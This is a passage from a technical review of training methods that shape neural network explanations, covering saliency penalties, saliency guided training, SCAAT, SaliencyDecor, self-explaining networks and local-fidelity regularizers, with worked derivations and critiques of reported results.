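The sums favour small maps on correct predictions and large maps on wrong ones. In their text, Halliwell and Lecue describe the reverse, saying that the terms penalize small maps on correct predictions and large maps on wrong ones. Gao and colleagues, who call the method "prediction-guided sparsity regularization", mention only its effect on wrong predictions, and their wording fits either reading.

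The abstract describes a different penalty, one on inaccurate maps when the predicted label is correct and on accurate maps when it is wrong. An accurate map here covers the object, which S cannot measure because it ignores position. Halliwell and Lecue planned a later version that does fit the abstract, replacing S with P, the pixel-wise cross-entropy between the map and a ground-truth map. P is high when the map misses the object, so P(1 − C) penalizes an inaccurate map on a correct prediction, and C(1 − P) penalizes an accurate map on a wrong one. The published loss has the same form with S in place of P, so in effect it treats a large map as an inaccurate one. The planned version would also need someone to mark the object in every training image, so it would be annotation-based training rather than a property penalty.

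Like any L1 penalty, S also falls when all the values shrink together, so it does not measure concentration either. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) raises this objection to L1 penalties on masks, which a network can lower by dimming the whole mask. It instead uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence that pulls the mask towards a chosen Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, so uniform dimming no longer automatically lowers the penalty.

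A network can even dim its Grad-CAM maps without changing its predictions. Suppose the score for "cat" is 3a and the score for "dog" is a, where a is the non-negative activation of one internal feature. Subtracting 3a from both scores gives 0 and −2a. The difference is still 2a, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of the cat score with respect to a falls from 3 to 0, which makes the cat map blank.

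### When the penalty shrinks the map

Halliwell and Lecue do not analyse how their loss acts on the map, but the answer follows from the published equations. Multiplying out the terms gives

(1 + λ)C + (2 − λ)S − 2CS

and the slope in S is 2 − λ − 2C. Where the slope is positive, a smaller map lowers the loss. At λ = 0.9, the value in the main experiments, the slope is 1.1 − 2C, so the pressure to shrink maps reverses only when C exceeds 0.55.

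How bad a prediction must be to reach 0.55 depends on the scaling. According to a footnote, C and S lie between 0 and 1 in the experiments when each is divided by the number of classes. If training used this division, then with two classes C = 0.55 would correspond to a cross-entropy of 1.1 (using natural logarithms), or a probability of about 0.33 for the correct class. A network that gives a cat image a 40% probability of "cat" would misclassify it, but training would still shrink the image's map.

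With a thousand classes, the reversal requires a cross-entropy of 550 nats. A network that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy of only 6.9 nats, so on ImageNet the loss almost always shrinks maps, for right and wrong predictions alike. The product 2CS becomes negligible, and what remains is close to

(1.9 · cross-entropy + 1.1 · mean saliency) / 1000

This is ordinary cross-entropy with a plain penalty on map size, and nothing in the penalty depends on whether the prediction is correct.

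### Accuracy and ablations

Halliwell and Lecue first tested the loss on photographs of cats and dogs. They took MobileNetV2, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, added a convolutional layer and a new output layer, and froze the rest. They trained one version with Grad-CAM maps and one with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer map of positive gradients. Accuracy was 97.6% with cross-entropy alone, 98.4% with Grad-CAM and 98.7% with Guided Grad-CAM.

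They also removed each of the two interaction terms in turn and used the structural similarity index to compare the resulting maps with the baseline network's. The table adds the slope in S for a well-classified image, derived from the equations. In cells with two values, the first is for Grad-CAM and the second for Guided Grad-CAM.

| Loss (λ = 0.9) | Slope in S | Slope at C = 0.05 | Similarity to baseline maps | Accuracy (%) |
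|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.1 − 2C | 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 98.4 / 98.7 |
| Without C(1 − S) | 1.1 − C | 1.05 | 0.76 / 0.50 | 98.3 / 98.6 |
| Without S(1 − C) | 0.1 − C | 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 98.5 / 98.4 |

As the slopes would suggest, the maps moved furthest from the baseline where the pressure to shrink was strongest, and stayed closest when removing S(1 − C) left almost no pressure on well-classified images. Accuracy did not follow this pattern. All six versions scored between 98.3% and 98.7%, including one whose maps were nearly the same as the baseline's. The gain in accuracy therefore probably did not come from the change in the maps. Halliwell and Lecue give no intervals for these figures, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

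The second experiment trained only the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, using 30,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy rose from 66% (95% interval 56% to 75%) to 70% (61% to 78%). The intervals overlap widely, and their width implies a test sample of roughly 100 images, so the gain is about four more images classified correctly. The Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM versions had identical accuracy, precision and recall.

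Training barely changed the ImageNet maps, which scored 99.8 and 99.4 out of 100 for similarity to the baseline's, although users still tended to prefer the new ones. The scaling of the loss may explain why the maps changed so little. If training divided the loss by a thousand, it also made every gradient a thousand times smaller, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the layer's weights would barely have changed.

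Another limitation, which Halliwell and Lecue acknowledge, is that the method updates one convolutional layer at a time, because Grad-CAM uses the gradients of a specific layer. That layer may not represent what the whole network has learned.

### Saliency guided training

Instead of penalizing the size of a map, training can check whether the features with low scores really are unimportant. Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi proposed such a method, saliency guided training, in 2021. Each step has four parts:

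1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature.
2. Mask the k features with the smallest absolute gradients, which gives an altered input X̃.
3. Compute the loss L(f(X), y) + λ · KL( f(X) ‖ f(X̃) ), where L is the ordinary prediction loss.
4. Update the parameters to lower this loss.

The second term of the loss is small when the network makes nearly the same prediction with and without the masked features. Suppose the network gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on the full image. The divergence is 0.002 if masking changes them to 0.88 and 0.12, but 0.226 if masking changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. In the second case, training makes the network less dependent on the masked pixels.

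The method needs no annotations and does not explicitly penalize the attributions. Gao and colleagues classify it as data augmentation guided by explanations, because the gradients only determine which altered image the network receives. It also requires less computation than a gradient penalty. Choosing the k lowest values is a discrete step that passes back no useful derivative, so the software does not have to differentiate a gradient.

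Masking can also expose a feature's effect that gradient penalties miss because the function has saturated. At x = 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat, so saliency guided training would select x for masking. Setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0, and the consistency term would penalize this change.

However, the remedy also makes the network rely less on x, even if x is good evidence for the label. The map was initially wrong about the network, and it becomes accurate only because training changes the network to match it. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the early gradients rank useful features low.

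Ismail and colleagues applied the method to images, text and time series, with convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. They reported better explanations with no loss of predictive performance. Later comparisons by other groups gave mixed results. *SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the method lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.0% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.7% to 65.3% on ImageNet. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) also reported a loss on CIFAR-10, from 94.6% to 92.9%, but small gains on Caltech-101 (94.5% to 94.7%) and a dataset of bird photographs (93.6% to 94.3%). Both groups used the method as a baseline for their own, and may have tuned it less carefully.

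*Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) applies a version of this idea, with adaptive masking, to medical images so that the network relies on the regions that matter for a diagnosis.

### SCAAT: adversarial changes to low-scoring pixels

Saliency guided training applies one fixed kind of alteration, whereas an adversarial search can look for the alteration the network is most sensitive to. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) combined saliency guidance with adversarial training to improve generalization in medical imaging. Xu and colleagues later used a related combination to improve the saliency maps themselves. Their method, SCAAT, lets the search alter only pixels with low saliency.

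For each image, the search finds the alteration δ that changes the prediction most, under two limits. No pixel may change by more than ε, and δ must be zero outside the share q of pixels with the lowest absolute gradients. The network then minimizes

L(f(X), y) + λ · D( f(X + δ) ‖ f(X) )

Xu and colleagues call D the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula they give is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions.

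A linear example shows how this differs from ordinary adversarial training. If the gradient of a score is (3, −1, 0, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, an unrestricted alteration can change the score by up to 0.45. With q = 0.75, the alteration must leave the first pixel unchanged, so it can change the score by at most 0.15. Training can reduce this maximum to zero by setting the other three entries of the gradient to zero and keeping the large one, which raises the Gini coefficient from 0.53 to 0.75. Ordinary adversarial training also shrinks the large entry, which helps explain why it can reduce accuracy more.

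The right share q differs between images, since a photograph that is mostly sky has more irrelevant pixels than one of a crowded street. SCAAT therefore adjusts q separately for each training image, raising it by a small step if the network still classifies the altered image correctly and lowering it if not. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 67.1% with a fixed q to 68.2%.

Xu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and PCAM, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue. They measured the entropy of the maps, which is lower for sparser maps, and how far the predicted score falls when random pixels replace the 20% of regions with the lowest attributions. A small fall means that those regions matter little to the prediction. Their summary measure of faithfulness is the fall from replacing the regions with the *highest* attributions divided by the fall from replacing those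 with the lowest. The last column of the table gives the fall for the highest attributions, calculated by multiplying the published ratio by the published fall for the lowest. Performance is accuracy, or AUC for PCAM, and the maps are plain gradients.

| Data and training | Performance | Entropy | Fall, lowest regions | Ratio | Fall, highest regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 0.910 | 5.89 | 0.220 | 2.18 | 0.48 |
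| CIFAR-10, saliency guided | 0.892 | 5.60 | 0.0146 | 17.1 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, SCAAT | 0.905 | 4.69 | 0.00018 | 960 | 0.17 |
| PCAM, natural | 0.928 | 5.61 | 0.0032 | 78.1 | 0.25 |
| PCAM, saliency guided | 0.911 | 5.30 | 0.00625 | 38.4 | 0.24 |
| PCAM, SCAAT | 0.933 | 4.56 | 0.00023 | 1030 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, natural | 0.687 | 5.49 | 0.0852 | 3.84 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, saliency guided | 0.653 | 5.21 | 0.0421 | 5.13 | 0.22 |
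| ImageNet, SCAAT | 0.682 | 4.45 | 0.00098 | 321 | 0.31 |

SCAAT gave the sparsest maps on all three datasets and reduced performance by at most half a point. The ratio rose from 2.18 to 960 on CIFAR-10 entirely because its denominator, the effect of replacing the lowest-scoring regions, fell almost to zero. The loss trains the network to achieve something close to this, although training changes pixels only slightly and the test replaces them completely.

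The numerator did not improve on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, replacing the highest-ranked regions lowered the score by 0.48 after natural training but only by 0.17 after SCAAT. The network may have become more tolerant of any image damage, or the top of the ranking may have become less informative. A comparison with replacing randomly chosen regions would help distinguish these explanations. The results therefore support the claim that SCAAT makes networks insensitive to the pixels that their maps rank low, but they provide no evidence that the maps became better at finding the pixels that matter most.

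On ImageNet, SCAAT raised the Gini coefficient from 0.455 to 0.601 and took 2.5 times as long as natural training. A version that searches with a single gradient step reached 0.578 and took 1.4 times as long, with about the same accuracy.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses nearly the same restriction for a different purpose. It protects the smallest set of pixels that accounts for more than half of the total gradient magnitude, and lets the adversarial search alter the rest. With the gradient (3, −1, 0, 0.5), the first pixel alone has two thirds of the total, so only that pixel is protected. The method uses the saliency map only to preserve accuracy on unaltered images while making the network more robust.

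### SaliencyDecor: masking with decorrelated features

Karkehabadi and colleagues trace noisy saliency maps to correlations among a network's internal features. If several features carry the same information, they argue, the gradient spreads over all of them and the map blurs. SaliencyDecor keeps the masking step of saliency guided training and adds a transformation called ZCA whitening. For a batch of m images with d internal features each, collected in the matrix Z, this is

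Z̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (Z − μ1ᵀ)

where μ contains the feature averages, 1 is a column of m ones, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. After whitening, every feature has variance 1 and no two features are correlated. To save computation, SaliencyDecor whitens groups of 64 features separately. The loss is

L(f(X), y) + α · KL( f(X) ‖ f(X̃) ) + λ · ‖Z̃ᵀZ̃ − I‖

with α = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and 25% of the input masked. The last term measures how far the whitened features are from being orthogonal. As printed, however, Z̃ᵀZ̃ is an m × m matrix that compares pairs of images. Comparing features requires Z̃Z̃ᵀ, so the formula probably has the transpose in the wrong place.

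The argument about correlation has a gap, because it concerns internal features while the map concerns pixels. Two internal features that both copy the value of pixel 5 are perfectly correlated, but the gradient with respect to the input is still nonzero only at pixel 5. Decorrelating features therefore doesn't necessarily sharpen maps, though it may well do so in practice.

| Dataset and network | Natural training (%) | Saliency guided (%) | SaliencyDecor (%) |
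|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 73.5 | 73 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6 | 92.9 | 95.1 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-18 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 95.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DeiT-Tiny | 72.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |

SaliencyDecor matched or beat natural training on every dataset. The last row is only weak evidence for the full method, because DeiT-Tiny is a vision transformer, and Karkehabadi and colleagues describe the objective for transformers as cross-entropy plus the decorrelation term, without mentioning masking. They also compare SaliencyDecor's 95.1% on CIFAR-10 with 90.5% for SCAAT, but the SCAAT figure is the one reported by Xu and colleagues, whose naturally trained network reached only 91.0%. Relative to its own baseline, SCAAT lost half a point, while SaliencyDecor gained half a point.

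The ablations are harder to explain. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a form of whitening alone cut accuracy to 81.4% and masking alone cut it to 92.8%, but the two together raised it to 95.1%. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the combination. The settings mattered little. Masking 50% or 75% of the input gave 94.8% and 95.0%, and changing λ by a factor of 100 moved accuracy by 0.15 points.

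The only numerical evidence for the quality of the maps comes from MNIST. Karkehabadi and colleagues removed pixels in the order of their saliency scores and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area means accuracy fell faster. The area was 5,353 for natural training, 4,459 for saliency guided training and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. They take this as proof of more precise maps, but accuracy would also fall faster if the network had become more sensitive to missing pixels. The comparison lacks a control in which random pixels are removed, which would show how much of the difference is due to this sensitivity.

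## Stability penalties on locally linear explanations

A linear model needs no attribution method, because its coefficients give the effect of each feature on the prediction. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but within a small enough region it often behaves almost like a linear model. Self-explaining networks compute coefficients for each input as part of the prediction, and a penalty makes these coefficients act like those of a linear model. A later method doesn't change the network's architecture, but penalizes the network when a separate linear model fits its predictions poorly.

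### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression and let a neural network choose new coefficients for every input. The model also replaces the raw features with a small number of concepts:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = Σᵢ θ(x)ᵢ h(x)ᵢ

Here h(x)ᵢ measures how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θ(x)ᵢ is the coefficient of that concept for this input. If an image has concept values (0.9, 0.2) and the coefficients for the digit 7 are (2, −1), the score for 7 is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. For tabular data, the concepts can be the features themselves, so h(x) = x. For images, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) learns the concepts, and people interpret each concept by looking at the training images that activate it most. One concept learned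 on MNIST seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

A locally linear form alone does not make the coefficients meaningful. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, give an example for a similar architecture. Suppose the target is x₁ + 3x₂, which equals 14 at (2, 4). The coefficients (1, 3) give 14, but so do (7, 0). A network can fit the target in this second way wherever x₁ ≠ 0 by using (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ as its first coefficient and 0 as its second. The prediction loss is the same for both solutions, although the second hides the effect of x₂.

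Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added the penalty

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

The first term, ∇ₓf(x), is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Jₓʰ(x) is the Jacobian of h, a table of each concept's derivative with respect to each input feature. The product θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x) is what the gradient would be if the coefficients were constants, and the double bars denote the length of the difference. When h(x) = x, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the penalty compares the coefficients directly with the gradient. In the example, the gradient is (1, 3), so the penalty is 0 for the coefficients (1, 3) and √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7 for (7, 0).

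The full loss is L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h, where L_y is the classification loss, L_h is the loss for learning the concepts, and λ and ξ are weights. Because L_θ contains a gradient, training needs double backpropagation.

### Coefficients can move without a penalty

By the product rule, the gradient of θ(x)ᵀh(x) is θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x) plus h(x)ᵀJₓᶿ(x), where Jₓᶿ contains the derivatives of the coefficients. The penalty is therefore the length of h(x)ᵀJₓᶿ(x), the change in the coefficients weighted by the values of the concepts. If one coefficient rises while another falls, these weighted changes can cancel.

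The penalty can be zero at every point except the origin even when the coefficients change sharply between nearby inputs. Take h(x) = x and f(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²), with coefficients x₁/f(x) and x₂/f(x). The coefficients equal the gradient, so the penalty is zero. But they are (1, 0) at the input (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) at the nearby input (0, 0.01). The penalty makes the coefficients agree with the gradient, which often makes them stable but does not guarantee it.

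Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability separately, by searching within a distance ε of each input for the neighbour x′ that maximizes

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A lower maximum means more stable coefficients. For the two inputs above, the ratio is 100.

### Stability and accuracy in self-explaining networks

On MNIST, test accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at λ = 1, the largest weight tried, with other weights in between. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending, and on a breast-cancer dataset, larger weights made the coefficients more stable at some cost in accuracy. Accuracy often rose with a moderate penalty, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attributed to its regularizing effect. They plot the trade-off between stability and accuracy without giving figures. With default settings, the self-explaining network reached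 82.02% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression.

The networks' own explanations were also much more stable than those from methods applied after training, including integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. The size of this advantage is uncertain, however. LIME used 100 random samples per explanation, so some of its instability may be sampling noise. The ratio also depends on the scale of the explanation, which differs between methods.

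To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed a concept by setting its coefficient to zero and checked whether the predicted probability fell more for concepts with higher scores. This test cannot detect the collapse in Hammer and colleagues' example. With coefficients (7, 0), zeroing the first removes the whole prediction and zeroing the second changes nothing, as the explanation implies.

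A later experiment shows that stable coefficients are weak evidence that a prediction is reliable. In 2026, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues trained a self-explaining network to detect malware in the firmware of connected devices (*Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*). They set the weight of the stability penalty to zero, so their results concern the architecture without the penalty. A ten-step adversarial attack that changed each byte by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 cut accuracy from 99.4% to 3%, but the coefficients before and after the attack still had a cosine similarity of 0.992 (1 means the same direction).

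An ordinary convolutional network of the same size had equally stable internal features, with a similarity of 0.990, and kept 46% accuracy. High similarity was therefore not an advantage of the self-explaining design. Georgiades and colleagues used one dataset and one random seed, and did not report the similarity between unrelated files, which would show how unusual 0.99 is.

Other researchers have reused the loss, including its stability term. For example, *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) adopts it for systems that learn to distribute a mobile network's resources.

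### Penalizing a poor local fit

Self-explaining networks require a special architecture. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, published in final form in 2020, proposed penalties for any differentiable model. They began with two measures of explanation quality. Neighbourhood fidelity is the average squared error of a linear explanation g around the input x:

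F = E[ (g(x′) − f(x′))² ]

where x′ is a random neighbour of x and f is the network. Stability is the average squared distance between the explanation at x and the explanation at the neighbour:

S = E[ ‖e(x, f) − e(x′, f)‖² ]

where e(x, f) is the explanation of f at x. Lower values are better for both.

The function f(x) = x² shows how the two differ. Let x = 1 and draw neighbours uniformly from 1 − r to 1 + r, with r = 0.1. A neighbour has the form 1 + u, and its output is 1 + 2u + u². The best line has slope 2 and cannot reproduce u², except for its average, r²/3, which the intercept absorbs. The remaining error is

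F = E[ (u² − r²/3)² ] = r⁴/5 − r⁴/9 = 4r⁴/45 ≈ 0.0000089

At the neighbour, the best line has slope 2(1 + u), so the slope has changed by 2u. If the explanation is the slope alone, the stability measure is

S = E[ (2u)² ] = 4r²/3 ≈ 0.013

An explanation can thus fit its neighbourhood almost perfectly and still change between neighbours. Its S is 1,500 times its F, though the two have different units. Both S and F come from the curvature of f, which other training methods limit directly. For ax², both are proportional to a², so flattening the curve lowers both.

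### Sampling neighbours during training

Running an explainer such as LIME at every training step would be slow, and its output may not be differentiable. Plumb and colleagues approximated the fidelity measure for each training example as follows:

1. Draw m neighbours of x from a normal distribution centred on x.
2. Compute the network's prediction for each neighbour.
3. Fit a linear model to these predictions by least squares.
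4. Add the average squared error of the fit, multiplied by a weight γ, to the prediction loss.

Least squares has an exact formula, so backpropagation can pass through the fit to the network's parameters. The printed procedure leaves out the intercept. Without one, the best line for x² in the example has a slope of about 1.007 instead of 2, and the error rises to 0.0033.

For d features, the fit takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations. It also needs more neighbours than coefficients, because otherwise a linear model can match every prediction exactly and the penalty is zero. The faster variant picks one feature at random, varies only that feature and fits a line along it. Apart from running the network, its computation grows only with m, and it needs fewer neighbours. On a dataset with 90 features, each training step took half as long.

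The less compute-intensive variant changes one feature at a time, so it cannot detect interactions between features. For example, x₁x₂ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so this variant always gives it a penalty of zero. The full penalty is r⁴/9 if both features vary independently and uniformly within r of the input.

The width of the neighbourhood also matters. After rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1, Plumb and colleagues trained with neighbours drawn at a standard deviation of 0.5 but evaluated explanations at 0.1. For the function x², the fidelity error with normally distributed neighbours is 2σ⁴, which is 0.125 at σ = 0.5 and only 0.0002 at σ = 0.1. A wide neighbourhood therefore gives a much stronger training signal, and on a housing-price dataset it generally gave the best fidelity even when the evaluation used close neighbours.

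### Results on tabular data

Plumb and colleagues tested both variants on seven regression datasets, with 20 training runs each. The table gives the results for four of them, in the order no penalty / full penalty / lower-compute variant. Fidelity and stability refer to LIME explanations of test examples.

| Dataset | Prediction error | Fidelity error | Stability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, 102 features | 0.49 / 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.110 / 0.079 / 0.080 | 0.022 / 0.005 / 0.018 |
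| Housing, 11 features | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.140 / 0.057 / 0.064 | 0.0047 / 0.0012 / 0.0025 |
| Red wine, 11 features | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.033 / 0.0025 / 0.0029 | 0.0013 / 0.00007 / 0.00016 |
| Song release year, 90 features | 0.583 / 0.557 / 0.548 | 0.117 / 0.029 / 0.058 | 0.037 / 0.0017 / 0.013 |

The full penalty lowered the fidelity error on every dataset with little effect on predictions. It also improved stability, even though it does not measure it, which is what one would expect if fidelity and stability both depend on curvature. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties on the network's weights had almost no effect on either measure, so the gains did not come from regularization in general.

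Prediction improved most where the data were nearly linear. On the "day" dataset, the full penalty cut the prediction error from 0.001 to 0.000002. Like the gene graph and the Fourier penalty, a preference for local linearity helps most when it matches the data.

The task was to predict death in hospital from the records of 9,104 patients. Accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 83.4% with the full penalty and 82.0% with the variant that needs less computation. LIME's fidelity error for the positive class fell from 0.182 to 0.051 with the full penalty and 0.085 with the variant. The improvement also held for MAPLE, an explainer that learns its neighbourhoods from the data with an ensemble of decision trees, although the penalty defines neighbourhoods differently. Plumb and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether such explanations are more useful to people.

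Plumb and colleagues also compared the full penalty with a self-explaining network on breast-cancer data. When tuned for accuracy, their model made far fewer mistakes, but LIME and MAPLE explained the self-explaining network better. With a larger penalty weight, which lowered its accuracy to about the network's level, their model had a LIME fidelity error of 0.0035, against 0.013 for the self-explaining network. These figures leave out the explanations that the self-explaining network produces itself, which had a fidelity error of only 0.000031 but a stability measure of 0.0021, against 0.000024 for LIME on the heavily penalized model. Plumb and colleagues call these results "generally comparable", but the network's own explanations fitted about a hundred times better and were about ninety times less stable.

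### The stability penalty used for images

A local linear model of individual pixels says little to a reader, so for images Plumb and colleagues judged saliency maps by their stability. The penalty they trained, however, does not contain the explanation. It is the average squared change in the network's *output*:

E[ (f(x′) − f(x))² ]

This penalty takes less compute because it needs no input gradient, but it rewards a different property. The table compares the three quantities for r = 0.1, with the slope as the explanation.

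| Function and input | Fidelity error | Change in explanation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² at x = 1 | 0.0000089 | 0.0133 | 0.0134 |
| x² at x = 0 | 0.0000089 | 0.0133 | 0.00002 |
| 2x at any x | 0 | 0 | 0.0133 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output penalty is nearly zero for x² at x = 0, although the explanation changes as much there as anywhere else. The penalty is large for 2x, whose explanation is constant.

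On MNIST, with neighbours that differed from the image by at most 0.05 per pixel, the penalty lowered the stability measure of the saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. Much of this fall could be due to smaller gradients. The measure squares the distance between maps, so dividing every gradient by 93 would produce the same improvement without changing the pattern of any map. Plumb and colleagues show a few maps that concentrate more clearly on pen strokes, which suggests that the pattern changed as well, but they do not report a measure that separates the two effects.

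### Why the prediction loss has to oppose the penalty

A linear explanation with all slopes equal to zero fits a constant function exactly in every neighbourhood, so a constant function scores perfectly on both of Plumb and colleagues' measures. A self-explaining network can do the same by setting all its coefficients to zero. Only the prediction loss pushes the network to use its input, so ignoring a useful feature must raise that loss by more than the curvature needed to use the feature raises the penalty.

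Suppose a model ax², with one parameter a, must predict the value 1 at x = 1. If the penalty is the stability measure, the loss is (a − 1)² + γ · 0.0133a², which is smallest at a = 1/(1 + 0.0133γ). With a weight of γ = 75, a is 0.5, so the model predicts half the correct value. If the penalty is the fidelity error, the same weight gives a = 0.9993, so a weight that barely affects predictions with one penalty can make them badly wrong with the other.

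Plumb and colleagues guarded against this by setting the penalty to between 0.1% and 10% of the prediction loss at the start of training, then choosing the weight that gave the best predictions on validation data. Without this precaution, raising the weight in the breast-cancer experiment made the model less accurate but improved the explanations' scores, with MAPLE's fidelity error falling from 0.039 to 0.0014.

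As with gradient penalties, a network can keep both losses low by being flat around each training example and changing only between examples. Wide neighbourhoods make this harder because the flat regions around examples with different targets begin to overlap.

### Later tests of local linearity

Hammer and colleagues applied a neighbourhood-fidelity penalty to a network that, like a self-explaining network, produces its own coefficients. They considered a penalty that matches the coefficients to the gradient (the square of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's penalty when h(x) = x), but rejected it as noisy and computationally demanding. Instead, they created neighbours by moving part of the way from one training example towards another with the same class or a similar target. Their penalty is the squared difference between the network's prediction for a neighbour and the prediction from the original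 example's coefficients.

They first used artificial data whose target was 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise. The table shows the coefficients for one test example from two networks, both of which also had an L1 penalty on the coefficients.

| | Correct value | Without fidelity penalty | With fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
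| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Test error of the network | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Both networks predicted well, but the one trained without the fidelity penalty attributed almost all of its prediction to the intercept, as if neither feature mattered. The L1 penalty encouraged this, since the absolute values it penalises sum to 0.61 in that explanation and 2.54 in the correct one. A sparsity penalty can therefore make an explanation false when nothing ties the coefficients to the network's behaviour.

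On seven real datasets, the fidelity penalty raised the average AUC from 0.808 to 0.818, although it lowered the AUC on two of them. Plain logistic regression, which is linear everywhere, did just as well, with an average of 0.820.

Tests of Plumb and colleagues' own penalties have been less favourable. Their paper gave an example from the housing data in which the number of features with a nonzero LIME coefficient, after rounding, fell from 11 to 7. But a good linear fit can still need many features. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) trained logistic regression and neural networks with both variants of the fidelity penalty and found, by its own measure of sparsity, that the models "do not provide sparse explanations".

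Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, adapted the fidelity and output penalties to images and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of photographs with ten classes each. They measured how quickly the predicted probability rises as the highest-ranked pixels are added to a blank image, and how quickly it falls as they are deleted. They concluded that neither penalty was suitable for improving these scores.

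For individual CIFAR-10 images explained with Grad-CAM, the fidelity and output penalties did only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores improved for 34.6% of images after fine-tuning without a penalty, 38.7% with the fidelity penalty and 41.9% with the output penalty. Yoshikawa and Iwata's penalty reached 57.8%, but it optimizes these two scores directly. A different test removes random regions and compares their total attribution with the fall in the prediction. Of the three penalties, only theirs gave consistent gains on this test for both datasets.

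## Stability of gradient maps, curvature and adversarial training

A linear model fits a network poorly wherever the output curves. Gradient maps are unstable in the same places, because curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, so it predicts about as well as a straight line. But its slope, 1 + cos(100x), falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.031, while the output rises by only 0.031. A gradient map would give x a large attribution at 0 and none at 0.031.

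With many features, the Hessian replaces the second derivative. It is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature, and the entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for feature i changes as feature j changes. A small step δ in the input changes the gradient map by about Hδ, so several training methods are designed to keep the Hessian small.

### A bound for a single unit

Bhusal and colleagues derived a limit on this change for a model with one unit, f(x) = a(wᵀx), where a is the activation function. Its gradient is a′(wᵀx) · w. If s = wᵀx for the original input and s′ = wᵀx′ for a nearby one, the derivation has three steps:

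1. Both maps are multiples of w, so the length of their difference is |a′(s′) − a′(s)| · ‖w‖.
2. The slope a′ cannot change faster than the largest second derivative allows, so |a′(s′) − a′(s)| ≤ max|a″| · |s′ − s|.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |s′ − s| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖x′ − x‖.

Together these give

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|a″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The weight norm appears twice because larger weights make the map longer and also make the same step move s further.

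For the logistic function, a(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the largest second derivative is 0.096. With a weight norm of 10 and a step of 0.1, the bound on the change in the map is 0.096 × 10² × 0.1 = 0.96. The true change can come close to this bound. For example, a step of 0.1 in the direction of w that moves s from −1.82 to −0.82 lengthens the map by 0.92, from 1.20 to 2.12. Halving the weights cuts the bound to a quarter, 0.24.

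Part of this improvement is only a change of scale, because halving the weights also halves the longest possible map, from 2.5 to 1.25. The bound still falls relative to that length, from 38% to 19%. Smaller weights also make the predictions less certain. For an input with s = 4, halving the weights lowers the predicted probability from 0.98 to 0.88.

For integrated gradients with baseline u, Bhusal and colleagues obtained the bound

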